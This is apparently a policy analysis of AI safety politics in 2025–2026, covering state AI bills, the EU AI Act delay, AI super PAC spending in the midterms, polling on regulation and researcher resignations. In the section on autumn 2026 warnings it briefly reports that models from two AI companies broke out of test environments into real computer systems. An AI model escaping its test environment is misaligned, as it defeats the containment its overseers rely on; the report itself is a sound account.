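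The parties disagreed about how to regulate. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight or self-regulation, and only 38% favored formal government rules, compared with 67% of Democrats. Republicans also gave much more weight to the views of private companies. The two parties were about equally willing to consult academics on specific questions of ethics or security.

Only about 2% of the offices replied, and those that did may have been unusually interested in AI. The sample included roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the survey could easily have missed a real gap of 15 percentage points between the parties. The parties' agreement on regulating quickly is therefore less certain than their disagreement about formal rules.

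Jacobson and colleagues also traced four sets of state legislation passed between 2019 and 2022, looking at four things that might divide the parties: how sponsors defined the problem, what kind of rule they proposed, who testified, and which existing policy area the bill fell into. In Idaho, a Republican proposed regulating software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. The bail industry helped write the bill because such software threatened its business. When legislators disputed the claim that the software was racially biased, the sponsor dropped the requirement to prove it was free from bias but kept a transparency requirement, and the bill passed unanimously.

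In 2021, Colorado considered a bill on discrimination in insurers' use of AI. Ten insurance associations testified against it or asked for major changes, twelve civil rights and consumer groups testified for it, and no academics appeared. The bill passed on a party-line vote. The next year, six academics supported a bill to limit facial recognition, while the police and other users of the technology were divided. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill.

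These cases suggest that safety groups should look for industries that AI threatens and bring in academics early. They do not prove that either step makes a bill bipartisan, because the Colorado bills also differed in subject and in whom they regulated. Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, so they could not tell whether the same methods had failed elsewhere.

Their most useful warning is about what they call pseudo-consensus. For example, Republicans may accept a notice requirement to head off a stronger rule, while Democrats accept it as a first step. SB 53 could be a similar case, since companies that welcomed its transparency rules may oppose Becerra if he asks for shutdown powers.

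### Delay in Europe

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, with duties taking effect in stages. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Negotiators for the European Parliament and member governments later agreed to delay most of these rules until December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery until August 2028.

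Dozens of European chief executives, including those of Airbus and the AI company Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. The Trump administration was also attacking European technology rules. More than a hundred civil society groups opposed reopening the law. But the Commission also had a practical reason for delay. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and some governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules.

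Lobbying and late preparation both made postponement more likely, so it is unclear from this case how much the companies' money mattered. The case resembles the American renewable energy laws that Stokes studied, which opponents weakened after they passed. The delay did not affect the separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. Advocates could protect future laws by including simple default requirements that apply if the detailed standards are late.

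### Explanations other than advocacy

Safety groups helped write SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and without them there might have been no bills to negotiate. But many of the same people campaigned for both SB 1047 and SB 53, so their work does not explain why Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second. A better explanation is that SB 53 was less strict. The RAISE Act supports this explanation, because Hochul signed it only after an agreement to remove its limit on releases. The stricter federal bills of 2026 are not evidence against it, since none has passed.

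The effect of company support is harder to separate from the effect of a bill's strictness. Anthropic was warmer towards SB 53 than SB 1047, but it already published a safety policy, so SB 53 required little new of it. Anthropic may have supported the bill because its duties were weaker, and that support may not have caused the bill to pass. Dependence on a friendly company can also restrain advocates. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and signed a November 2026 statement condemning Anthropic, said that numerous safety groups privately agreed with the statement but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed it. Nobody has published a count of those groups.

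State officials had their own reason to resist preemption, since even a governor or attorney general who doubts every warning about AI may object to losing power to Washington. Preemption also has to get through the same veto points as any other bill. If each attempt had the 17% chance of success from the earlier example, five independent attempts would all fail about 39% of the time, even without unusually good advocacy. The real attempts were not independent, and some never became complete bills, but the five failures are still weaker evidence of advocates' strength than they first appear.

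Before the midterms, many Democrats announced AI proposals to influence what their party would do if it won. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that some Democrats feared Republicans would push through a bill of their own in the weeks before the new Congress. Introducing a strict bill in late November or December carries little risk for a sponsor, because opponents have almost no time to force a difficult vote. 2027 will be a better test of the bills, when committees can amend them and companies have a reason to lobby against particular clauses.

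Advances in AI changed the politics too. Bullock traces the White House's new concern about security risks to Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Previously, the administration had mainly tried to preempt AI safety laws. By December, its new Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, a requirement that advocates had failed to keep in either SB 53 or the RAISE Act. An executive deadline can take effect much faster than a statute, but a president can also withdraw it without a vote.

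## The 2026 US elections as a test of AI money

In August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws, technology investors and executives announced a super PAC network called Leading the Future. It had about $100 million for the November 2026 midterms. Public First, a rival network that wanted stronger AI safeguards, started a few months later. Unlike lobbying reports, super PAC filings show how much money went for or against each candidate, so anyone can compare the spending with the election results.

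### The two networks and their donors

*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and a single national standard in place of state laws. It supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through American Mission.

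Public First also has separate arms for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy) and Republicans (Defending Our Values). Much of its money comes from a nonprofit, Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that the nonprofit gave Jobs and Democracy nearly $10 million in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

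Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. The company barred the nonprofit from using any of the money to influence federal elections, but revealed this only after a journalist asked about the donation, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Many journalists had wrongly assumed that the gift would pay for campaign advertisements. When the company gave another $20 million in July, it announced that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election to federal, state or local office (Anthropic, 2026).

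The gifts may still have helped Public First's election work indirectly. A nonprofit of this kind can campaign for candidates only if that isn't its main activity, which usually means spending less than half its budget on campaigning. If Public First Action spends $20 million on public education, it can spend almost $20 million of other donors' money on elections.

According to a news article republished by Rep. Lieu's office, both networks support some safeguards, including protection for children, and disagree most about preemption. Their candidates don't always split the same way on that issue. Defending Our Values supported Alex Mealer, a Texas Republican who told the Texas Tribune that she wanted to help write President Trump's AI framework into law. That framework calls for Congress to override state AI laws deemed unduly burdensome.

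Most of the advertisements in Texas did not mention AI, probably because polls showed that most voters were sceptical of it. American Mission's television spot for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, called him a "MAGA warrior" and referred to technology only as a way to "defeat China". Gober's victory in the primary therefore doesn't show that voters wanted lighter AI regulation, though he would know who had paid for the advertisement.

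### What each side spent

Journalists and watchdogs published several totals, which cover different groups and periods.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $43.3 million | all AI super PACs in congressional races until mid-June, including $23.5 million from Leading the Future and $16.6 million from Public First |
| about $50 million | all AI super PACs until late June: $22 million from the industry side and nearly $28 million from the safety side |
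| $50.7 million | the two networks in the primaries |
| $7.4 million | Leading the Future in the general election, until October 26 |
| about $10 million | Leading the Future in the whole general election |
| $79 million | all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, whole campaign |

The first row comes from OpenSecrets, as quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, and the second from Transformer's count. The safety side's total is higher in the second row partly because of late spending in one New York primary, and partly because Transformer includes smaller safety groups. Transformer's figure for the industry side is later than OpenSecrets' but lower, so the two must also differ in what they count as election spending.

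*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives the figure for the primaries. Subtracting that and Leading the Future's $10 million from the $79 million leaves about $18 million for Public First's general election spending and all the smaller groups. This estimate is rough because the totals come from different trackers.

In the primaries, then, safety advocates were not clearly the poorer side. But Leading the Future had more in reserve. It said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). At the end of June, Public First Action put its total at over $80 million, at least $20 million of which could not be spent on elections.

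### The New York primary

In October 2025 Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, entered the Democratic primary for Manhattan's open 12th Congressional District seat, where the Democratic nominee was almost certain to win the general election. Leading the Future chose him as its first target a month later. He was then nowhere near the front of the field, according to *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025).

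Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Other safety groups raised the total on his side to $19 million, including almost $2 million from a super PAC founded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. Micah Lasher still won the June 23 primary with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second.

The result was hardly a victory for Leading the Future, because Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that on election night Lasher told the two AI companies he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you".

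Safety groups outspent Leading the Future by about two to one and lost, but the race is a poor test of whether spending decides elections. Lasher was the favourite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him. Together with Leading the Future's $8 million, that came to $18 million, almost as much as the safety groups spent for Bores.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group that OpenAI subpoenaed, credits the attack with making Bores a serious candidate. He told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits beforehand and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. The attack made Bores famous, but it also brought in most of the $19 million, which paid for a lot of favourable advertising, so nobody can tell how much of his rise was due to a backlash.

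Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat. A person familiar with its strategy said the group was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale, according to a news report republished by Encode AI.

### The November results

Among November's competitive races, the industry spent the most on the Senate election in South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centres, spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the AI spending for Graham at nearly $4.1 million. The table combines White's and Sataua's figures for seven races in which either network took part.

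| Race | Network and candidate | Spending | Result for that network |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, for Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million, including Building the Future | lost |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | $509,000, in the primary | lost |
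| Florida 25th | Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $260,000 | won |
| Florida 25th | Public First, for Scott Singer (Republican) | $857,000 | lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First, for Rhett Marques (Republican) | $960,000, in the primary | lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $274,000 | won |
| Colorado 8th | Public First, against Gabe Evans (Republican) | $600,000 | won |

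Five of the six Republicans whom the networks supported lost, and both Democrats who benefited from their spending won. A candidate's party therefore predicts these results better than which network paid, and 2026 was a very good year for Democrats. *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) attributes the results to the Iran war and rising costs, which had undermined President Trump's agenda. Rich backers with no particular interest in AI lost too. Vivek Ramaswamy, for example, spent millions on his own campaign in Ohio and lost.

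On the same day, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Data centres lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). This is a striking result for an industry that needs many more data centres, but such measures are most likely to reach the ballot where residents are already angry. Their anger was mostly about issues other than AI safety. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity costs and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. Blocking a data centre in one town does not make any model safer, since the developer can build elsewhere, but safety groups could find allies among people who have just defeated a technology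 company in their own town.

### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future's approach came from Fairshake, a super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry built for the 2024 elections. Fairshake attacked a few critics, supported friendly candidates in both parties, and afterwards claimed to have won 91% of its races. In 2026 it told a newsletter that it had won 86 of 93, or 92%.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted the races slightly differently and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, or 84 of 92 (91%). If Fairshake had lost every competitive race, it could still have advertised a win rate of 80%. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost.

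Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. A donor who wants a grateful legislator may reasonably give to a likely winner, but that candidate's victory doesn't show whether the money changed the result.

Losses can mislead as well, since super PACs, like lobbyists, may spend the most on fights they are losing. Two Ohio Senate races show how hard it is to judge a super PAC's influence by either wins or losses. Fairshake spent heavily against the Democrat Sherrod Brown in 2024 and took the credit when he lost his seat. But Trump won Ohio by 11 points that year, and Brown lost by less than four. In 2026, crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning, and he won. The national mood probably mattered more than the money in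 both years. A fairer test would compare a candidate's share of the vote with that of similar candidates whom no super PAC helped or attacked.

Money may matter more in primaries, where all the candidates belong to one party and voters know less about them. American Mission paid for nearly half the advertising that supported Gober in his Texas primary. Crypto super PACs put $48.5 million into competitive primaries, and $30.8 million went to winners. In a safe district, the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress, so an industry can gain allies there without winning a close race in November.

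### Whether the money frightens lawmakers

One new member of Congress has little effect on AI policy, but Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PAC strategies are partly meant to send a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future signaled that it would target anyone who pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First signaled that it would support them.

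Crypto offers the best example of deterrence. After Brown's defeat, the head of the crypto company Coinbase said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". In 2025, members of both parties voted for a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted. Some Democrats may have voted for it because they feared Fairshake. But voters had also just elected a president and Congress that favoured crypto, so the law might have passed anyway.

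Wilkins's *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* quotes advice to some Democrats that in many cases it would be "easier to say nothing" about AI. Val Hoyle, an Oregon congresswoman endorsed by the super PAC Leading the Future, told Transformer that AI "must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people", then quickly backtracked. She seems to have worried about both her voters and the super PAC.

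These are anecdotes, and successful deterrence is hard to observe because a frightened legislator doesn't introduce a bill. Researchers could look for it by tracking legislators who had sponsored AI bills before August 2025. If the threat worked, those who faced a difficult primary should have dropped the subject more often than those who were safe or retiring. Researchers would also need to account for other reasons to stay quiet, such as pressure from party leaders. Private messages or interviews with former staff could show what legislators feared.

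The public record suggests that AI money did not strongly deter politicians from supporting regulation. Lasher kept the same AI platform as the man whom Leading the Future had attacked, and members of Congress proposed stricter AI bills in late 2026 than a year earlier. But the threat of such spending may have deterred some members before the New York primary and weakened afterwards.

A super PAC can also afford to punish only a few people. In late October, Leading the Future's network had $34 million, enough for about four campaigns the size of the one against Bores. It could attack most of the sponsors of a strict bill if there were five, but if there were 60, each would have about a 7% chance of being attacked. Safety groups could therefore make sponsorship less frightening by recruiting many sponsors before any of them goes public.

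### Matching the money or campaigning against it

Public First partly matched its opponents' spending. The main benefit may have been to reassure legislators, who are harder to intimidate when they expect help. According to Transformer, the mere belief that Anthropic's money was behind Public First made the network look like a credible counterweight. Such reassurance costs little, but it can disappear when people learn the truth. Matching also made the New York primary look like a feud between two AI companies, and Lasher could win applause by rejecting both.

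Other groups attacked the industry for spending the money at all. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* campaign brought together more than 50 organisations to ask politicians to reject Leading the Future's support. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which advertisements criticised the technology industry, compared with two such advertisements from Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024. In North Carolina, one advertisement attacked Buckhout for her support from an AI super PAC. Candidates and their parties paid for many of these advertisements, so safety groups gained publicity without raising the money themselves.

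The attacks may have affected donors as well as voters. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion article in In These Times, claims that rejecting technology money helped candidates win. However, its two writers campaigned against that money, and most of their examples are Democrats who won in a Democratic year.

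Tech Oversight, which wants Democrats to keep using the message, found that the advertisements most often linked technology companies to data centres, the cost of living and corruption. A candidate who wins by campaigning on electricity bills has not promised to do anything about testing dangerous models. The message could also turn AI safety into a Democratic cause and make it harder to win the Republican votes that a Senate bill needs.

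With smaller budgets, safety groups would probably do better to publicise their opponents' spending widely and save direct spending for a few legislators whom the industry attacks, especially in primaries. They would first need to disclose their own donors, including Public First Action's. They would also need Republicans to criticise the industry's spending. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator, kept promoting AI safety after the White House pressed him to drop a transparency bill. He criticised AI super PACs and technology oligarchs throughout his campaign for the state Senate, and he won his race on the same day Bores lost.

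## Expert warnings, resignations and public opinion on AI

Polls help explain why the AI industry's super PACs mostly advertised on other subjects in 2026. Large majorities of Americans already wanted rules on AI before that autumn's warnings and resignations, but few treated AI as a priority, so legislators could ignore public opinion at little risk.

### Support for AI safety rules

In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that promotes American leadership in technology, 80% of adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans held this view. Since 79% of respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, at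 least 59% must have held both views.

Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted. Other questions appear in Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025), Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research.

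| Poll | Date and sample | Choice | For rules or caution | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | 2025, US adults | keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
| Balara | December 2025, registered voters | develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
| Verasight | June 18–19, 2026, 1,690 US adults | support or oppose independent review of the most powerful systems before release | 89% | 11% |
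| Quinnipiac University Poll | released September 30, 2026, US adults | support or oppose making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% | 9% |
| Navigator Research | October 2026, Americans | more or less regulation of AI | 66% | 12% |

Support for independent checks was about as high in June as in late September, after the best-known warnings. In the October poll, 61% of Republicans and 62% of frequent AI users wanted more regulation. In an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters in June, mandatory standards were more popular than every alternative, but the institute campaigns for regulation and chose the alternatives (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

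These questions probably overstate support for any particular bill because they mention slower development or competition with China, but not higher prices or taxes. Support for California's 1978 nonsmoking measure fell sharply when the tobacco industry's pollster attached a high cost to it. AI companies could test a licensing bill the same way, and safety groups would benefit from doing so first.

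### How many people make AI a priority

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of the sample expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, and only about 2% expected extinction and included it. Those who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to rank AI highly.

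AI then quickly became a higher priority for the public. Navigator Research asked people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who picked AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest rise of any issue that year. By October, AI was level with crime and taxes, but far behind inflation (61%), jobs (44%) and healthcare (41%).

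A poll that lists issues reminds people of ones they might not otherwise mention. When Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults in July to name the country's most important problem in their own words, fewer than 0.5% mentioned advancing technology. Shortly before the November elections, Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war.

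### Whether Congress follows public discussion

Daniel Schiff, who co-wrote the experiment on emails to state legislators, has also studied whether members of Congress pay more attention to AI after the public does. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected about 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 and 1,477 from members of Congress. A simplified version of the test is

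*C*ₜ = *a* + *b* · *C*ₜ₋₁ + *c* · *P*ₜ₋₁ + error,

where *C* is how much members of Congress tweeted about AI in a given period and *P* is how much the public did. If *c* is above zero, public attention helps to predict what Congress will talk about next, even after allowing for what Congress was already talking about.

Public attention to AI predicted Congress's attention, and this was the strongest link among the public, Congress and the press. But it held only for AI in general and for its economic benefits. Public discussion of ethics, which included safety, bias and human rights, did not predict Congress's attention to it. Members of Congress tweeted about ethics about as often as innovation (413 tweets against 417), so they were interested in the subject, but their interest doesn't seem to have followed the public's.

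A prediction of this kind doesn't prove that the public caused the change, because both groups may have reacted to the same news. Twitter users also differ from the general public, and a tweet commits a legislator to far less than a vote does. The data end three years before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone in Congress was discussing human extinction. Still, the result gives safety groups a reason to explain what an AI failure would do to jobs and businesses, as well as why risking one would be wrong.

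### The warnings of autumn 2026

Senior researchers had left AI companies over safety before. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems.

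On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards AI that improves itself and were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 115 million views within a day or so.

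The same week, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling AI much more capable than people. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the campaign for a moratorium on state AI laws, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, invited other senators to a briefing on AI's dangers.

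Neither company immediately answered questions from the Associated Press, though Anthropic had recently promised to put safety before speed when the two conflict (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). On September 9, Paul Christiano, OpenAI's former alignment chief, joined OpenAI's board and warned that people would permanently lose control of superintelligence without better safety methods. Later that month, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused training its most capable models.

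By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". According to the news site Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when needed. On October 8, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio went further in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

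### What the warnings did and did not change

Coxon's resignation almost certainly caused the burst of attention in the week after it, including the senators' remarks. It probably also contributed to the rise in salience but can't explain all of it, because four of the 14 points in Navigator Research's figures came before September. The other ten came while Americans were also hearing about the summer's security failures, an election campaign and new models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was released within a week of the resignation.

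Lichtenberg points out that more senior people had already said much the same as Coxon, so the argument alone does not explain why his post spread so much further. One likely reason is that Americans were already angry about data centres. Polls showed opinion turning against the buildings in February and March 2026, and by September 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity rates. Hubinger's agreement also made the warning harder to dismiss. Luck may have played a part too, since people share what they see others sharing. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call this an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because it keeps appearing. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence for or against Coxon's warning.

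Several other changes can't be credited to the warnings. Most Americans already supported safety rules a year earlier. Their general view of AI had also worsened beforehand. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a survey of 3,152 adults in June, found less optimism than in 2025 about AI's effect on jobs and the economy. After the resignation, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll. The November votes against data centres and for Democrats also had mainly other causes.

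The stricter federal bills are harder to attribute to the resignations, because other events also preceded them. Researchers could learn more from a daily survey that covered the days before and after September 8, or by checking whether the legislators who first mentioned extinction that week later sponsored a bill.

### Staying, leaving or working independently

People who stay at an AI company see models before the public does and can object before a release. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, safety researchers working from inside companies have won a substantial share of computing power for their work. Hubinger's case also shows that an employee's warning can be influential because it embarrasses the employer. But employees have careers and shares to protect, and a company can cite its safety staff as evidence that it is responsible while it keeps building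 more powerful systems.

Leaving can make a warning more believable. AI companies are often accused of talking up the danger for their own gain, a charge that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also mentions, and resigning weakens it. Coxon could answer that he had left Anthropic two months before he would have received any shares, although he still owned some in OpenAI (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). However, people who resign lose their access, and the size of their audience is hard to predict. Coxon's post drew about 19 times as many views as Leike's and more than 100 times as many as Sharma's.

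The case for Bengio's advice depends on how many people follow it. A company can replace one researcher in weeks, perhaps with someone less likely to object. If a hundred left together, the company might have to slow down, or it might continue with fewer people checking its models. The advice is most persuasive for staff who mainly make models more capable, since their departure removes no safeguard. Staff who can stop a dangerous release have a better reason to stay.

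In a Navigator Research poll that let Americans choose up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48% picked experts outside government and industry, while 21% picked AI companies. But these experts usually can't examine an unreleased model unless the company lets them. A law requiring outside evaluation would make them less dependent on the company's permission.

### What whistleblower laws protect

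California's SB 53 bars large AI developers from punishing certain employees who report serious dangers. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger to the public, and they must report it to the authorities or to someone in the company with power to act. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company.

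Coxon would probably have had no protection under that law. He trained models and posted his warning on X. He was worried about what competition would lead Anthropic to do, but he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat its competitors. Whistleblower laws are designed for evidence of a particular wrong, such as a hidden test result, whereas most of the famous AI warnings have been forecasts.

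Employment contracts matter more for people who want to give general warnings. Until press reports revealed them in May 2024, OpenAI had agreements under which departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. A ban on such terms would protect people who make forecasts as well as those who disclose evidence. Senator Chuck Grassley proposed federal protection for AI whistleblowers in May 2025. Safety groups should find this unusually easy to argue for, because people can support it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

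### Whether extreme warnings cost credibility

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, explained the reaction to Coxon by saying that fear sells. Experts who warn of extinction also risk looking foolish even if their estimates are correct. If the chance of disaster within ten years is 10%, there is a 90% chance that the decade will pass without one. These experts can limit the damage to their credibility by pairing the forecast with claims that others can check sooner, such as how often models break out of test environments.

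The published estimates are also easy to confuse. Hubinger's figure was for extinction within ten years. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. Axios describes Hinton's 10% to 20% as the chance of extinction, while Lichtenberg describes it as the chance of a catastrophe. A legislator who compares these numbers may see a consensus that doesn't exist, or mistake a difference in definitions for a real disagreement.

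Some of the disagreement among experts is real, and the experiments on scientific consensus suggest that people worry less when they learn that experts are divided. But there is little sign that the autumn's warnings made the public dismissive. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Experts could start with misuse because it worries more people and because many of the same tests and reporting rules would also help with loss of control.

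### The case for and against mass protest

Protests cost little compared with television advertising and can show legislators that some voters care enough to give up their time. PauseAI and Stop AI have organised protests against the most advanced AI. In 2025 activists in several countries went on hunger strike, including one who spent a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. PauseAI's American director, Holly Elmore, has said that its protests are often very small because people who understand AI safety tend not to like protesting. Olson's free-rider problem is probably another reason, since people who want regulation would benefit from it whether or not they protested.

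Transformer reports the most relevant comparison, Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads. The public disliked its tactics, but Social Change Lab, which studies protest, credits it with making home insulation a much more prominent issue, after which moderate groups won policy changes. Researchers call this a radical flank effect. The effect can also be negative, when violence or disruption discredits everyone who shares the cause. One favourable case does not show which result is more common.

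The writer Anton Leicht opposes building a mass movement for AI safety. He expects that simplistic slogans and unworkable demands would take it over, and that lawmakers would associate serious organisations with cranks. Advocates who want to work with people angry about data centres already face this risk, because some of those people care about water use and have no view on testing models. Supporters of a mass movement answer that experts underestimate the public, and that a movement can include people with different complaints if they agree on one demand.

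AI safety groups probably gain more from protest when an issue is obscure than when senators are already discussing it. By October 2026 AI was already in the news, and the groups needed constituents to ask for a particular bill. A lawful rally or phone campaign suits that purpose better than a road blockade. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, but it can't control other activists. After OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in late 2025 over a reported threat from a Stop AI activist, PauseAI and Stop AI both had to issue statements condemning violence.
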